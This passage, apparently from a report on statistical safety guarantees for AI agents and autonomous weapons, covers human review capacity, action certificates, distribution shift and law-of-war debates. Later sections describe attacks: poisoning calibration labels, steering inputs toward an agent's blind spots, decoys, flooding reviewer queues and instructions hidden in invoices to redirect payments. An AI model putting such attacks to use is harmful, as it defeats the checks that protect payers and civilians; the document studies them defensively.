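Reviewers can also be worse than the system they check. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a reviewer who was right 90% of the time reduced overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. An operator therefore has to measure the reviewers' accuracy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer, and if the queue exceeds it, the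 operator must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

At the largest scale, people can review only a tiny share of what agents do. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reports that its staff review about 50 agent runs a week. The paper conservatively estimates that this is less than 0.01% of the agents' activity.

### Requiring evidence for each action

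A reviewer with two minutes needs to see quickly what the agent intends to do and why. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, designed a record for this purpose, called an action certificate. The system builds it in five steps:

1. Before the action, decide whether the agent may proceed, must simulate the action first, needs approval or must stop.
2. Open a record of the action.
3. Write down the assumptions the agent relied on.
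4. Wait for a person's approval if the rules require it.
5. Record the outcome and the evidence for it.

The certificate can also record who requested the action, who has final authority, where any data will go, whether the account belongs to the company or an individual, and whether anyone can reverse the action. For a payment, a reviewer could see that the agent took the account number from an email and assumed the email was genuine.

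Wang tested the system on 24 scenarios in four kinds of software environment, 96 cases in all. The system sent 28 cases (29.2%) for review, required a simulation first in 20, blocked 24 and let the other 24 proceed. All 96 decisions matched the benchmark's intended answers, while a set of fixed rules matched 56. The perfect score is weak evidence, because Wang maintains both the benchmark and the system and has not published the scenarios or the exact thresholds.

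The system collected only 51.6% of the execution records it expected. Some environments report an action only after it has happened, so a reviewer can examine it but can't prevent it. Wang's certificates label these cases "observe-only", which at least stops anyone from mistaking a later inspection for prior approval.

The name comes from proof-carrying code, an older technique in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. An action certificate doesn't prove that the action is harmless or that anybody weighed the reasons well. An agent could list "no civilians nearby" among its assumptions without having looked. But unlike an error rate, the entry would give a reviewer something specific to question before the strike, and an investigator evidence of what the agent had relied on.

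### Saving review for what nobody can undo

If reviewers can't check every action, it makes sense to reserve their time for those that are hard to reverse. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an irreversibility budget for military agents. Each use of a tool gets an irreversibility score between 0 and 1, and the agent keeps a running total. When the total reaches the commander's limit, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. Sahoo illustrates the idea with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each, but reports no experiment.

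A running total can catch a series of small steps that together commit a commander to something serious, but it is less suitable for large steps. If one of those drones were armed and each strike scored 1, it could carry out five strikes before the budget made it pause. A commander who must assess every strike would need a separate rule that pauses the drone before each one.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) builds and tests a financial version for office agents. The system prices each risky action against a reserve of money, holds back any action that costs more than the reserve has left, and substitutes a safer one. For example, the agent logs a proposed deletion instead of deleting the data, or drafts a large payment for a person to approve. In a live test, three language models proposed changes to a database, and the system prevented all losses when the reserve was small.

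The same action may go ahead without a person's approval if the reserve is larger. That is reasonable for a company risking its own money. It would be a poor way to decide whether anyone needs to check for civilians before a strike, because the civilians' safety would depend on how much of the budget earlier strikes had used.

Separate thresholds for towns, separate budgets for recipients and limits on the worst 5% of strikes all give guarantees about populations, though smaller or more relevant ones. Referring a case to a person can produce an assessment of the case itself. An officer can look at the road, see the bus and refuse the proposed strike on the radar vehicle, but only if the system refers it. In the example with 10,000 proposals, nobody assessed 8,000 of them, including 60 that were harmful, because their risk scores were low. If a duty requires a person to assess every action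 of a certain kind, the system has to refer all such actions, whatever their scores, to reviewers with enough time to examine each one.

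## When conditions differ from those used for calibration

An army that calibrated its weapon mostly in open country may later have to fight in towns. In the earlier example, 0.2% of the weapon's decisions in open country were harmful, compared with 16.2% in towns, and only 5% of its decisions were in towns. If the fighting moves and half of the decisions are now in towns, the average harm rate becomes

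0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 16.2% = 8.2%

The weapon and its harm rate in each kind of place haven't changed, but the average is now more than eight times the 1% limit. The proof doesn't cover this because it requires past and future cases to be exchangeable. A difference between the cases used for calibration and those encountered in use is called distribution shift. It can arise because the world changes, because an agent's steps depend on one another, or because the agent's own actions or updates change the cases it encounters.

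### How far the harm rate can rise

Total variation distance is a common measure of shift. For any event, such as "the target is in a town" or "the strike is at night and harmful", one can compare its probability during calibration, P, with its probability in use, Q. The distance is the largest such difference:

d = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The value of d is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the example, the share of decisions in towns rises from 5% to 50%, so d is 0.45.

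Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove a lemma that limits how much a shift can change an average. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold met its budget before the shift, then

expected loss in use ≤ α + d

With a budget of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, the bound is 0.06, or six times the budget. A distance of 0.05 means that at most 5% of the probability has moved from some cases to others, and at worst the loss on all of it rises from 0 to 1. The average loss comes close to the bound, at 5.95%, if one decision in 20 is of a new kind in which the agent always acts and always does harm, and the rest keep their 1% rate.

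For larger losses, the bound rises by the distance multiplied by the maximum loss. If a strike can kill up to 40 civilians and the limit is an average of 0.1 deaths, a distance of 0.05 raises the bound to 2.1 deaths.

The bound can also be much too pessimistic. For the weapon in towns it is 46%, while the true rate is 8.2%. But designers who know only the distance, d, can't rule out the worst case. They could calibrate to a stricter budget, α − d, to leave room for the shift, but only if d is smaller than α. A shift of five percentage points may therefore matter little to someone who accepts 20% errors, but no stricter budget can leave room for it under a 1% limit.

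Designers seldom know the distance in advance, because it depends on cases that haven't happened yet. Once the weapon is in use, engineers can compare the share of decisions in towns with the share in the calibration data. The distance is at least as large as the difference between these shares. It may be larger, because it covers outcomes as well as the features the system records, and the harm rate within towns may have changed too. Rare new dangers also take time to appear in the data. If a new kind of situation makes up 1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 cases include none.

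### A school in an outdated target record

A change can be particularly hard to detect if the system's own information stays the same. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes satellite images showing new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who relied on the old record, without comparing newer images with older ones, could easily have taken the whole site to be military.

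Press accounts blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system powered by Palantir's software. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Former officials said that such systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

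US investigators submitted their official findings to US Central Command in April, Egypt Independent reports. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

Nothing published suggests that a statistical guarantee was involved in the strike, but a similar error could undermine one. If a record still lists a school as a barracks, a system that relies on the record will treat the school like any other barracks, and comparing recorded features with the calibration data will show no shift. If labellers use the same record to decide which past strikes were harmful, they will not label a strike on the school as harmful. The guarantee would then limit only how often the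 system disagrees with the record. The duties to keep target information current and to cancel an attack when new facts make it unlawful apply whether or not anyone has detected a shift.

### Giving more weight to relevant cases

If designers know how the mix of cases has changed, they can reweight the calibration cases to correct for it. Each case gets a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in calibration. If the share of decisions made in towns rises from 5% to 50%, each town case gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each case in open country gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The designers then apply the usual rule to the weighted losses.

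Reweighting works only if the weights are right and the harm rate for given features has not changed. For example, weights based on location can't correct for residents who start sheltering in vehicle depots.

Reweighting also reduces the amount of usable evidence. Statisticians measure what is left with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The 50 town cases among the 1,000 calibration cases now carry half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is only 190. The rule also has to treat the next case as harmful and count it at its own weight, which is 10 for a town. The corrected average for a decision in a town starts at 10/1,010, or 0.99%. With a 1% budget, the weapon may act there only at a threshold that would have let through no harmful action anywhere in the calibration set.

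Farinhas and colleagues offer a method for designers who don't know the new mix. The designers fix the weights in advance, usually giving recent cases more weight. The expected loss is then at most α plus a penalty, which is a weighted average of distances. Each distance measures how much the probabilities would change if the new case and one calibration case swapped places. If the cases are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the ordinary guarantee applies.

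Suppose the cases are independent and their distribution shifts by at most 0.00005 from each case to the next. With 1,075 equally weighted cases, the penalty can be as high as 5.4 percentage points. One of the paper's experiments gives each case 99% of the weight of the case after it, which would limit the penalty to about one percentage point. But those weights add up to less than 99, however many cases the designers collect. Since the rule adds 1 for the next case, the smallest usable budget is just above 1%. A designer who needs a smaller budget has to give older cases more weight and accept a larger penalty for drift.

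A simpler remedy is to collect new labelled cases and calibrate again. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) does this for language models that solve mathematics problems and withhold doubtful answers. The method can adapt to a new subject with a few hundred labelled problems and without retraining the model. On one set of harder problems, calibration reduced wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, below the target of 6.5%. Fresh calibration also helped in Rahman and colleagues' tests on tool calls. But the new guarantee still assumes that future cases resemble the new sample. If an army moved to a different city, it would need a few hundred labelled decisions from there before the guarantee could apply to its weapon, and the fighting may have moved elsewhere before the army had collected them.

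### When one mistake leads to another

An agent's own mistakes can also take it into unfamiliar conditions. The earlier figure of an 18.2% chance of at least one harmful step in a 20-step errand (1 − 0.99²⁰) assumes that the steps are independent. If they are dependent but each still has a 1% rate of harm overall, the chance of at least one harmful step can be anywhere from 1%, when all the harm falls in the same errands, to 20%, when no errand has more than one harmful step.

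Dependence between steps can also raise the rate per step. Suppose engineers measured the 1% rate only on steps that followed a harmless one. After a harmful step, the next has a 50% chance of being harmful because the agent is now on the wrong screen. The share of errands with any harm is still 18.2%, since the first mistake is no more likely than before. But the expected number of harmful steps per errand rises from 0.20 to 0.37, and the average rate per step is almost 1.9%.

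*ToolChain-CRC* deals with this by calibrating on whole runs. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as complete runs are exchangeable. The system combines the risk scores of the steps, s₁ to s_T, into one score for the run:

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_T)

Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give a run score of about 0.5, so several moderate risks can be enough to stop a run. A check on the final answer alone could miss them, for example if an agent writes a convincing summary of the wrong document.

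The method also has a correction for drift, which gives more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. The paper reports tests of both features on simulated agents whose document searches and tools became less reliable partway through. The target was for at most 8% of all runs to be failures that the system accepted. The table gives the rates after the change, averaged over 20 repetitions.

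| What the threshold was based on | Simulated chain of tools | Document search and tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| Whole run | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Whole run, with drift correction | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from looking at the whole run, and the drift correction added little. The low failure rates also came with more interventions. In one run of the document-search test, the full method intervened in 85% of cases, compared with 75% for the method that looked only at final answers.

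The theorem for drift is weaker than these results might suggest. It adds a term to α for the remaining difference between old and new runs, and assumes that risk changes no faster than a fixed multiple of that difference. *ToolChain-CRC* acknowledges that no method can certify the same risk level after drift without such an assumption. Designers must estimate both the multiple and the difference. When the paper did so on a shifted benchmark, the median margin for drift and sampling error was 67.5 percentage points, although only 0.3% of runs were accepted failures. A margin that large is a useful warning that conditions have changed, but it is too loose to serve as a limit on harm.

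An alarm can monitor agents already in use by keeping a running product that grows when the observed risk is above the target and tends to shrink when it is below. The alarm stops the agent when the product reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a δ of 5%. If the risk stays acceptable, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is then at most 5%, however long the agent runs. This limits false alarms, but not the harm an agent can do before a justified alarm.

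### When the agent itself changes

Developers often retrain an agent to make it more useful, and the new version may act in situations where the old one did not. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy known to be safe. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Because the designers know these probabilities for both the old and new policies, they can calculate the weights for this kind of shift exactly.

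For example, suppose an agent can choose a routine action, which is harmless, or a bold action, which does harm in 10% of cases. The safe policy chooses the bold action 2% of the time, so its harm rate is 0.2%. A new policy chooses the bold action 50% of the time, 25 times as often as the safe policy, which would raise the harm rate to 5%. If the designers cap this ratio at 5, the agent can choose the bold action at most 10% of the time, and the harm rate is at most 1%.

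Nobody knows the harm rate of each action beforehand, so the method sets the cap using the safe policy's record. It starts with a cautious cap and raises it while the reweighted estimate of harm, plus a correction for limited data, stays within the budget. When the agent is running, the system draws proposed actions and rejects some to keep to the cap. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical questions and the design of biological molecules, among other tasks. In the molecule task, a moderate risk limit improved the results because the agent wasted fewer attempts on designs that could not work.

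No finite cap would allow an action that the safe policy never takes, because that action has no record. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same and only the agent's choices change. This is plausible for a model answering exam questions, but much less so for a weapon. After a first strike on a main road, drivers may switch to side streets, and the same choice of target would then endanger different people. An enemy may also change its behaviour on purpose.

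### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

Another approach makes no assumption about how cases arise, and corrects the agent's caution as results come in. In *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), the system updates its threshold after every decision:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (α − loss)

The learning rate, η, determines the size of each adjustment. With a 1% budget and an η of 0.05, one harmful action lowers the threshold by 0.0495 and each harmless decision raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 99 harmless decisions to bring the threshold back to where it was.

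The proof requires that some threshold, τ_safe, is low enough to bring the average loss within the budget over any K decisions. For an agent that can refer everything, K is 1. From a starting threshold of τ₁, the average loss over the first t decisions is then at most

α + ((τ₁ − τ_safe)/η + K) / t

This guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent has chosen. But if the agent's threshold starts at 0.9 and is safe only at 0.1 or below, the bound on the rate of harmful actions after t decisions is 1% + 17/t. The bound is 18% after 100 decisions and takes 1,700 decisions to fall to 2%. The first 17 decisions could all be harmful, because it takes 17 harmful actions to push the threshold below 0.1.

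The guarantee therefore covers only the long-run average. Later caution offsets early harms in the calculation but doesn't help the people who were harmed. A good record also makes the agent less cautious, because every harmless decision, including a decision to refer, raises the threshold. The rule targets a harm rate of about 1%, so if the agent does less harm than that, the rule keeps loosening the threshold until the agent does more harm or the threshold reaches its upper limit.

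Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of a robot crossing an area full of pedestrians, whose movements came from real recordings. The goal was to keep the robot's average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. The robot avoided collisions when η was high enough for it to adapt quickly, but hit people when η was close to zero. Even a robot that meets the target could hit someone, because its distance can average two metres and still fall to zero at some moment.

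The rule also requires prompt feedback on whether each decision did harm. A robot can measure its distance from a pedestrian immediately, but an army may take weeks to learn who was in a building. During that time, the weapon would keep using a threshold that should already be lower.

### A limit for one deployment at every moment

Some users can't wait for a long-run average. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, imagine a hospital that uses a language model, updated weekly, to answer clinical questions. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of matters such as dosage. A cluster of failures in the first thousand answers breaches the contract, however good the next hundred thousand are.

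Their system considers 15 possible thresholds. For each one, it keeps a running product that grows as evidence builds up that answers within that threshold fail less often than the budget allows. It certifies a threshold once the product is large enough. It uses the highest certified threshold and releases no answers until it has certified one.

The resulting guarantee is path-wise, meaning it covers the actual sequence of answers in one deployment rather than an average over many deployments. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of released answers that fail stays, at every moment, below the sum of α, an allowance for drift, and a term that shrinks as more answers are released. The guarantee requires that answers with higher risk scores fail at least as often as those with lower scores, and that any drift between resets stays within limits set in advance.

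To test the method under shift, Khosravi and Huo put exam questions in orders that would be difficult for it, such as easy ones first. They used 12 settings with medical questions and four with school mathematics, and ran each ten times. The budgets were between 5% and 20%.

| Method | Settings with a run over budget | Settings with no answers released | Highest final failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
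| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 11.4% |
| Ordinary conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 14.6% |
| Non-exchangeable conformal prediction | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 17.2% |
| Online adjustment (adaptive conformal inference) | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 23.2% |
| No safeguard | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 31.5% |

In two of the mathematics settings, ordinary conformal risk control exceeded its 5% budget in all ten runs, with final failure rates of 5.4% and 14.6%. The 5.4% is weak evidence that the guarantee failed, because it is a share of released answers, while the original theorem limits failures as a share of all proposals. The 14.6% is harder to explain without the shift in conditions. The online method's poor result doesn't contradict its theorem, which covers only the long-run average.

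Conformal Selective Acting never went over budget, but it released no answers in nine settings. The paper's abstract, however, says it avoided such refusals everywhere. Refusing was probably right in most of the nine settings. The model got 31.5% of the medical questions wrong, and even without a shift the method found no usable threshold for budgets of 5% or 10%.

The guarantee is also looser than "at every moment" suggests. The experiments on exam questions used a δ of 0.10, for which the theorem gives only an 80% probability that the guarantee holds. The guarantee also includes an allowance above the failure budget, which shrinks as more answers are released. Leaving out an unspecified constant, the main part of this allowance is about 20 percentage points after 100 released answers and two points after 10,000, so an early cluster of failures could fit within it. In a separate mathematics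 test with a 40% budget, the running failure rate reached 57.7% in at least one run, even after the first 500 released answers. The paper did not count this as a violation because it was within the allowance.

The method needs a quick and reliable check on both withheld and released answers, because it learns from both. In another test, when the researchers checked only one answer in ten, certification took ten times as long and six of 20 runs went over the limit at some point, compared with one of 20 when they checked every answer. In the hospital, the check comes before the decision to release, so staff could simply withhold every answer that fails. An army has no automatic check for whether a strike's expected civilian harm would be excessive. With a reliable one, it could assess each strike directly.

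## When an opponent chooses the inputs

An opponent looks for the cases an AI agent gets wrong and sends it more of them. A fraudster can word an invoice to mislead a payment agent, and an enemy can disguise a vehicle to mislead an autonomous weapon. When fighting moves into a town, the weapon's inputs also change, but for reasons unrelated to its weaknesses.

Suppose an opponent can steer a share q of the inputs into a region where the agent always acts and always does harm, while the other inputs keep their usual harm rate, α. The overall harm rate is then

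q + (1 − q) × α

If q is 0.2 and α is 0.01, the rate is 20.8%, almost as high as the total variation bound allows. Halving α would lower it only to 20.4%. A stricter threshold would help if the agent gave the steered inputs high risk scores, but a competent opponent picks inputs with low scores.

An opponent who can experiment can exploit even rare failures. If 1% of possible disguises fool the agent, someone who tries 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. The calibration data contain no information about how often attacks will occur, because the opponent decides that.

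### Calibrating on a simulated attack

Designers can try to anticipate the opponent by calibrating on altered inputs. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tested this on language models that classify network connections, from a description, as normal or as a type of attack. Conformal prediction turned each classification into a set of possible labels, with a 95% target for including the right one. Li then randomly altered features that an attacker can control, such as the number of packets sent. The share of sets that included the right label fell to about 84% on one benchmark, 36% to 39% on another and 8% to 9% on a third.

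Reweighting the old calibration cases did not restore the target coverage on any of the three benchmarks. Calibrating on traffic altered in the same way brought coverage back to about 95%, but on the second benchmark the average answer then contained more than four of the five possible labels, so an analyst would learn little from it.

Li next simulated an attacker who tries 20 alterations of each connection and keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the right label. On the second benchmark, coverage fell again, to 87% for one language model and to between 76% and 79% for another. Coverage had stayed near the target when the attacker could consult only a different model, so access to the detector's own scores made the attack much more effective.

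In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) studied the same approach for images. They altered the calibration images to mislead the network, changing each colour value by at most 8 or 16 steps on a scale of 255. With a 90% target, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% only for a limited range of attack strengths. According to their theorem, a stronger simulated attack shifts this range without widening it, but they report that it widened in their experiments. They used a simple one-step attack for both calibration and testing, so the results are little evidence of how coverage would hold up against an opponent who searches harder.

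### Allowing for the worst permitted change

Robust conformal prediction protects against every change within a stated set, including the worst one. For an agent with a risk score, it takes three steps:

1. Name the changes an opponent may make, for example any change to the sensor readings of total size ε or less.
2. Bound how far these changes can move the risk score. If the score never moves by more than L times the size of the change, an opponent can lower it by at most L × ε.
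3. Lower the threshold by that amount.

In the earlier example with a 2% budget, the calibrated threshold was just below 0.58. If L is 5 and ε is 0.02, an opponent can lower a score by at most 0.10, so the agent should act only on scores below 0.48. Any altered proposal that scores below 0.48 would have scored below 0.58 without the alteration, so the agent would also have acted on it at the old threshold with unaltered inputs. The expected harm is therefore still at most 2%. But the agent now has to refer all the unaltered proposals that score between 0.48 and 0.58.

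The second step is the hard one because L is difficult to compute for most neural networks. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks whose design keeps L at or below 1. It tests them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a 90% target and changes of size 0.02. The average answer contained 111 categories and coverage was 97.4%, so the method was more cautious than necessary. An older method returned all 1,000 categories every time and took 7.9 seconds per image, while the new one took 0.012 seconds. An answer with 111 categories is still far too vague for an agent that needs to identify what it sees.

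Massena and colleagues also show how to keep the ordinary, smaller answer sets and bound how far an attack could reduce their coverage. They found that an earlier paper's proof of such a bound contained a mistake, which a later paper repeated. Their own bound needs an additional labelled data set and holds for all sizes of attack at once, with a probability the user chooses.

Another way to bound the score works with any network. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and finds the share of copies, p, whose score for a possible answer passes a threshold. A small change to the input can't move this share far, because noisy copies of the original and the altered input look much alike. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the change has size r or less, the share cannot fall below

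Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if r is half of σ, a share of 60% can fall to 40% but no lower. A system that normally requires 60% of the copies to pass before it includes an answer must then include it at 40%.

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) showed that designers need to compute this bound only once, rather than for each calibration or test case as in earlier methods. On small images in ten categories, about 150 noisy copies per image were enough to give small answer sets, compared with about 2,000 for the best previous method. Without noise or any other protection, coverage dropped to nearly zero under very small attacks.

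Wider margins can also help an opponent who wants the agent to do nothing. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack that makes answer sets as large as possible without needing to know the defender's target. Such an attack on an agent that refers unclear cases to reviewers would fill their queue. The guarantee would still hold, but hurried reviewers would miss more of the harmful proposals.

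### What a worst-case guarantee adds

If the ordinary method's set contains the right answer for an unaltered input, the robust method's set will still contain it after any permitted change to that input, so an opponent can't turn that success into a failure by choosing among those changes. An ordinary average guarantee doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that nobody picks the inputs.

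Robust coverage is still an average over inputs as they were before the opponent altered them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) states the underlying assumption that the opponent may alter each input slightly but does not control the mix of inputs. An enemy who parks every radar vehicle beside a school violates this assumption by changing the mix, without altering any sensor reading.

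A certificate for a single input is a stronger guarantee because it is a proof about that input rather than an average over many inputs. It is sound if the network's answer stays the same under every permitted change to the input. Zargarbashi and colleagues compared such certificates with a substitute that takes less computation, which they calibrated to wrongly approve at most 5% of images on average. The table shows their results on ImageNet for changes of size 0.14.

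| Method | Guarantee | Images approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | For each approved image | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap substitute | On average | 56.1% | 51 |
| Substitute first, full certificate if it refuses | On average | 72.4% | 829 |

The substitute wrongly approved 2.3% of all images, or about 4% of those it approved. Its designers recommend it only for tasks that can tolerate a limited error rate, such as auditing large data sets. Even the full certificate in this test is slightly statistical, because it relies on random noise and holds with 99.9% confidence. Methods that analyse the network's equations directly can remove this doubt, but they usually require access to the network's internals and are hard to apply to large models.

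A certificate also proves only that small changes to the image would not change the network's answer. The answer was certified and correct for 56% of the images, and certified but wrong for another 14%. If a weapon mistakes a bus for a radar vehicle, a certificate may prove that it would make the same mistake after any small change to the image. An officer who sees a certificate can rule out slight interference as the reason for the label, but still has to check that the label is right.

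### False records in the calibration set

An opponent can also corrupt the data behind the guarantee before the agent goes into use, which is known as poisoning. In the earlier example with 199 labelled proposals, a 2% budget allowed three harmful actions to run. Suppose an opponent gets the four harmful proposals with the lowest risk scores relabelled as harmless. The calibration rule now counts those four as harmless and lets through three others, so seven harmful actions run. With the true labels, the corrected average would be 8/200, or 4%, which is double the budget.

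If an army uses local reports to label past strikes, an opponent's false reports about who died could have the same effect as breaking into a database.

If designers know that at most m labels are false, they can assume that each false label hides a harmful action:

(sum of losses + m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 cases and a 2% budget, allowing for three false labels means setting the threshold below the score of every proposal labelled harmful, and allowing for four means referring every proposal. Small budgets can therefore allow for only a few false labels.

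This correction does not cover false training data, which can change the risk scores themselves. Scholten and Günnemann's *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) considers an opponent who can make limited changes to both the training and the calibration data. It calls an answer set "coverage reliable" if the opponent cannot remove answers from it and "size reliable" if the opponent cannot add any. The defence combines the predictions of several models trained on separate parts of the data, which limits how many models one false record can affect. As with altered inputs, the proof depends on a limit on what the opponent can change.

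### Decoys, disguises and planted instructions

These proofs usually allow only tiny changes to an image. A change of size 0.14 on ImageNet can alter one colour value in one pixel by 36 steps out of 255. If an opponent spreads it evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value changes by less than a tenth of a step. By the same measure, a painted patch that covers 1% of the image and shifts its colours by half the scale is about 140 times as large. Camouflage nets, decoy vehicles and smoke change an image by much more than the proofs allow.

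Certifying text models is no easier. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a model that sorts news articles by topic, and allowed an opponent to insert tokens, which are words or parts of words. The full certificate covered 89.3% of articles with one inserted token but only 14.6% with five. The substitute that needs less computation covered 70.7% and 4.5%. An instruction hidden in an invoice to redirect a payment can easily be longer than five tokens. A false report from an informant may be an entirely deceptive document rather than an altered version of an existing text.

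The permitted changes don't have to be small if designers can list exactly what an opponent controls. Li retrained the intrusion detectors to use only features that the simulated attacker could not change, directly or indirectly. No attack attempt changed the model's input text, so the attack had no effect on coverage. Detectors that used all the features had lost almost all their coverage under the same attack. The restricted detectors were 7 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ordinary traffic.

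This protection depends on the list being accurate. Li found the indirectly affected features by trial, which can miss some. The remaining features included the number of packets the other computer sent back, and a real attacker might influence that by making different requests. A payment agent is a clearer example. If software takes the recipient's account only from a list the owner approved beforehand, and checks it against the owner's request, nothing written in an invoice can add a new account. This is less convenient for the owner, because the agent can't pay a new supplier without asking.

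Such a list is hard to draw up for a weapon, which has to recognise its target by shape, heat, movement or radio signals. An enemy can imitate or hide all of these to some extent, and can also watch which decoys attract strikes and build more of them. Tests against known tricks, including the adaptive tests on tool calls described earlier, show how well a defence works against those tricks but can't establish the limits of what an opponent will try next.

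### Deception as a foreseeable circumstance

Under the law of armed conflict, commanders have to expect enemy deception. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of hacking, false signals and other countermeasures. It holds that users must understand how a weapon would react to these before they activate it. It compares this to guided munitions, where the user has to know how the guidance works and whether false GPS signals or smoke could defeat it to judge whether an attack is lawful. By this standard, a harm rate from a test range with no opponent leaves out the effect of countermeasures, which the user is required to consider.

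Suppose the loitering weapon is searching for radar vehicles near a main road, and intelligence suggests that a third of the matching signals in the area now come from decoys. A strike is then a third less likely to destroy a real radar, but just as dangerous to people on the road. If Schmitt and Schauss are right that the attacker should weight the military advantage by its probability, the expected advantage falls by a third, and a strike that was proportionate before may no longer be. The commander needs an estimate of the share of signals that come from this enemy's decoys on this day, and can't get it from the weapon's calibration data.

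Decoys could also make the target profile unreliable. If the enemy fits civilian trucks with transmitters that imitate the radar, the weapon may strike a truck even though its sensors and software work as designed. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. A robustness certificate could help to show that slight sensor interference would not trigger a strike, but somebody must find out what the enemy has put on the trucks to know whether they would.

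## Legal arguments over relying on a tested error rate

To know how often the loitering weapon mistakes other vehicles for radars, a commander has to rely on tests that other people ran, perhaps years earlier. Lawyers disagree about how much of the commander's duty those tests can satisfy. Some think a commander may trust an autonomous weapon's measured performance, as with any other equipment. Others, including the ICRC, think that a commander who leaves the choice of target to a machine knows too little about each strike, and that technical performance alone can't make up for this.

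### Duties of people and facts about weapons

The argument for relying on tests starts from the view, taken in the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. The person using a weapon must therefore be able to judge whether an attack is proportionate, but the weapon doesn't have to be. That person may treat the weapon's tested behaviour as one of the facts of the situation, like the weather or the range.

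US policy relies heavily on such tests. The Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, calls for realistic testing to show that a system will work as anticipated, even against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target.

The ICRC accepts part of this argument. It agrees that a human always makes the decision to launch, and that machines may carry out certain technical tasks. But it holds that people must judge both whether each attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to comply with the law. Tests can inform the second judgement, because nobody can decide whether a sensor is good enough for a particular road without some idea of how often it is wrong. The two sides disagree mainly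 about what else the commander has to know.

### Bombs that miss and weapons that choose the wrong target

Commanders already rely on error rates for ordinary munitions. Engineers describe a bomb's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius around the aim point within which half of the bombs land. If the misses follow a circular normal distribution centred on the aim point, the chance that a bomb lands more than a distance r away is

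P(miss > r) = 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

If a bomb has a circular error probable (CEP) of 10 metres, half of the bombs land within 10 metres of the aim point, about 6% land more than 20 metres away and 0.2% more than 30. Nobody expects the commander to know where a particular bomb will fall. Defenders of autonomous weapons can ask why the law should treat a 1% chance of striking the wrong vehicle any differently.

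One difference is that the commander chose the aim point. In this example, 99% of the bombs land within 26 metres of it, so the commander can find out who is inside that circle and can move the aim point away from a house. The loitering weapon searches 15 square kilometres, about 7,000 times the area of the circle, and the commander doesn't know which part of the search area a mistake would affect.

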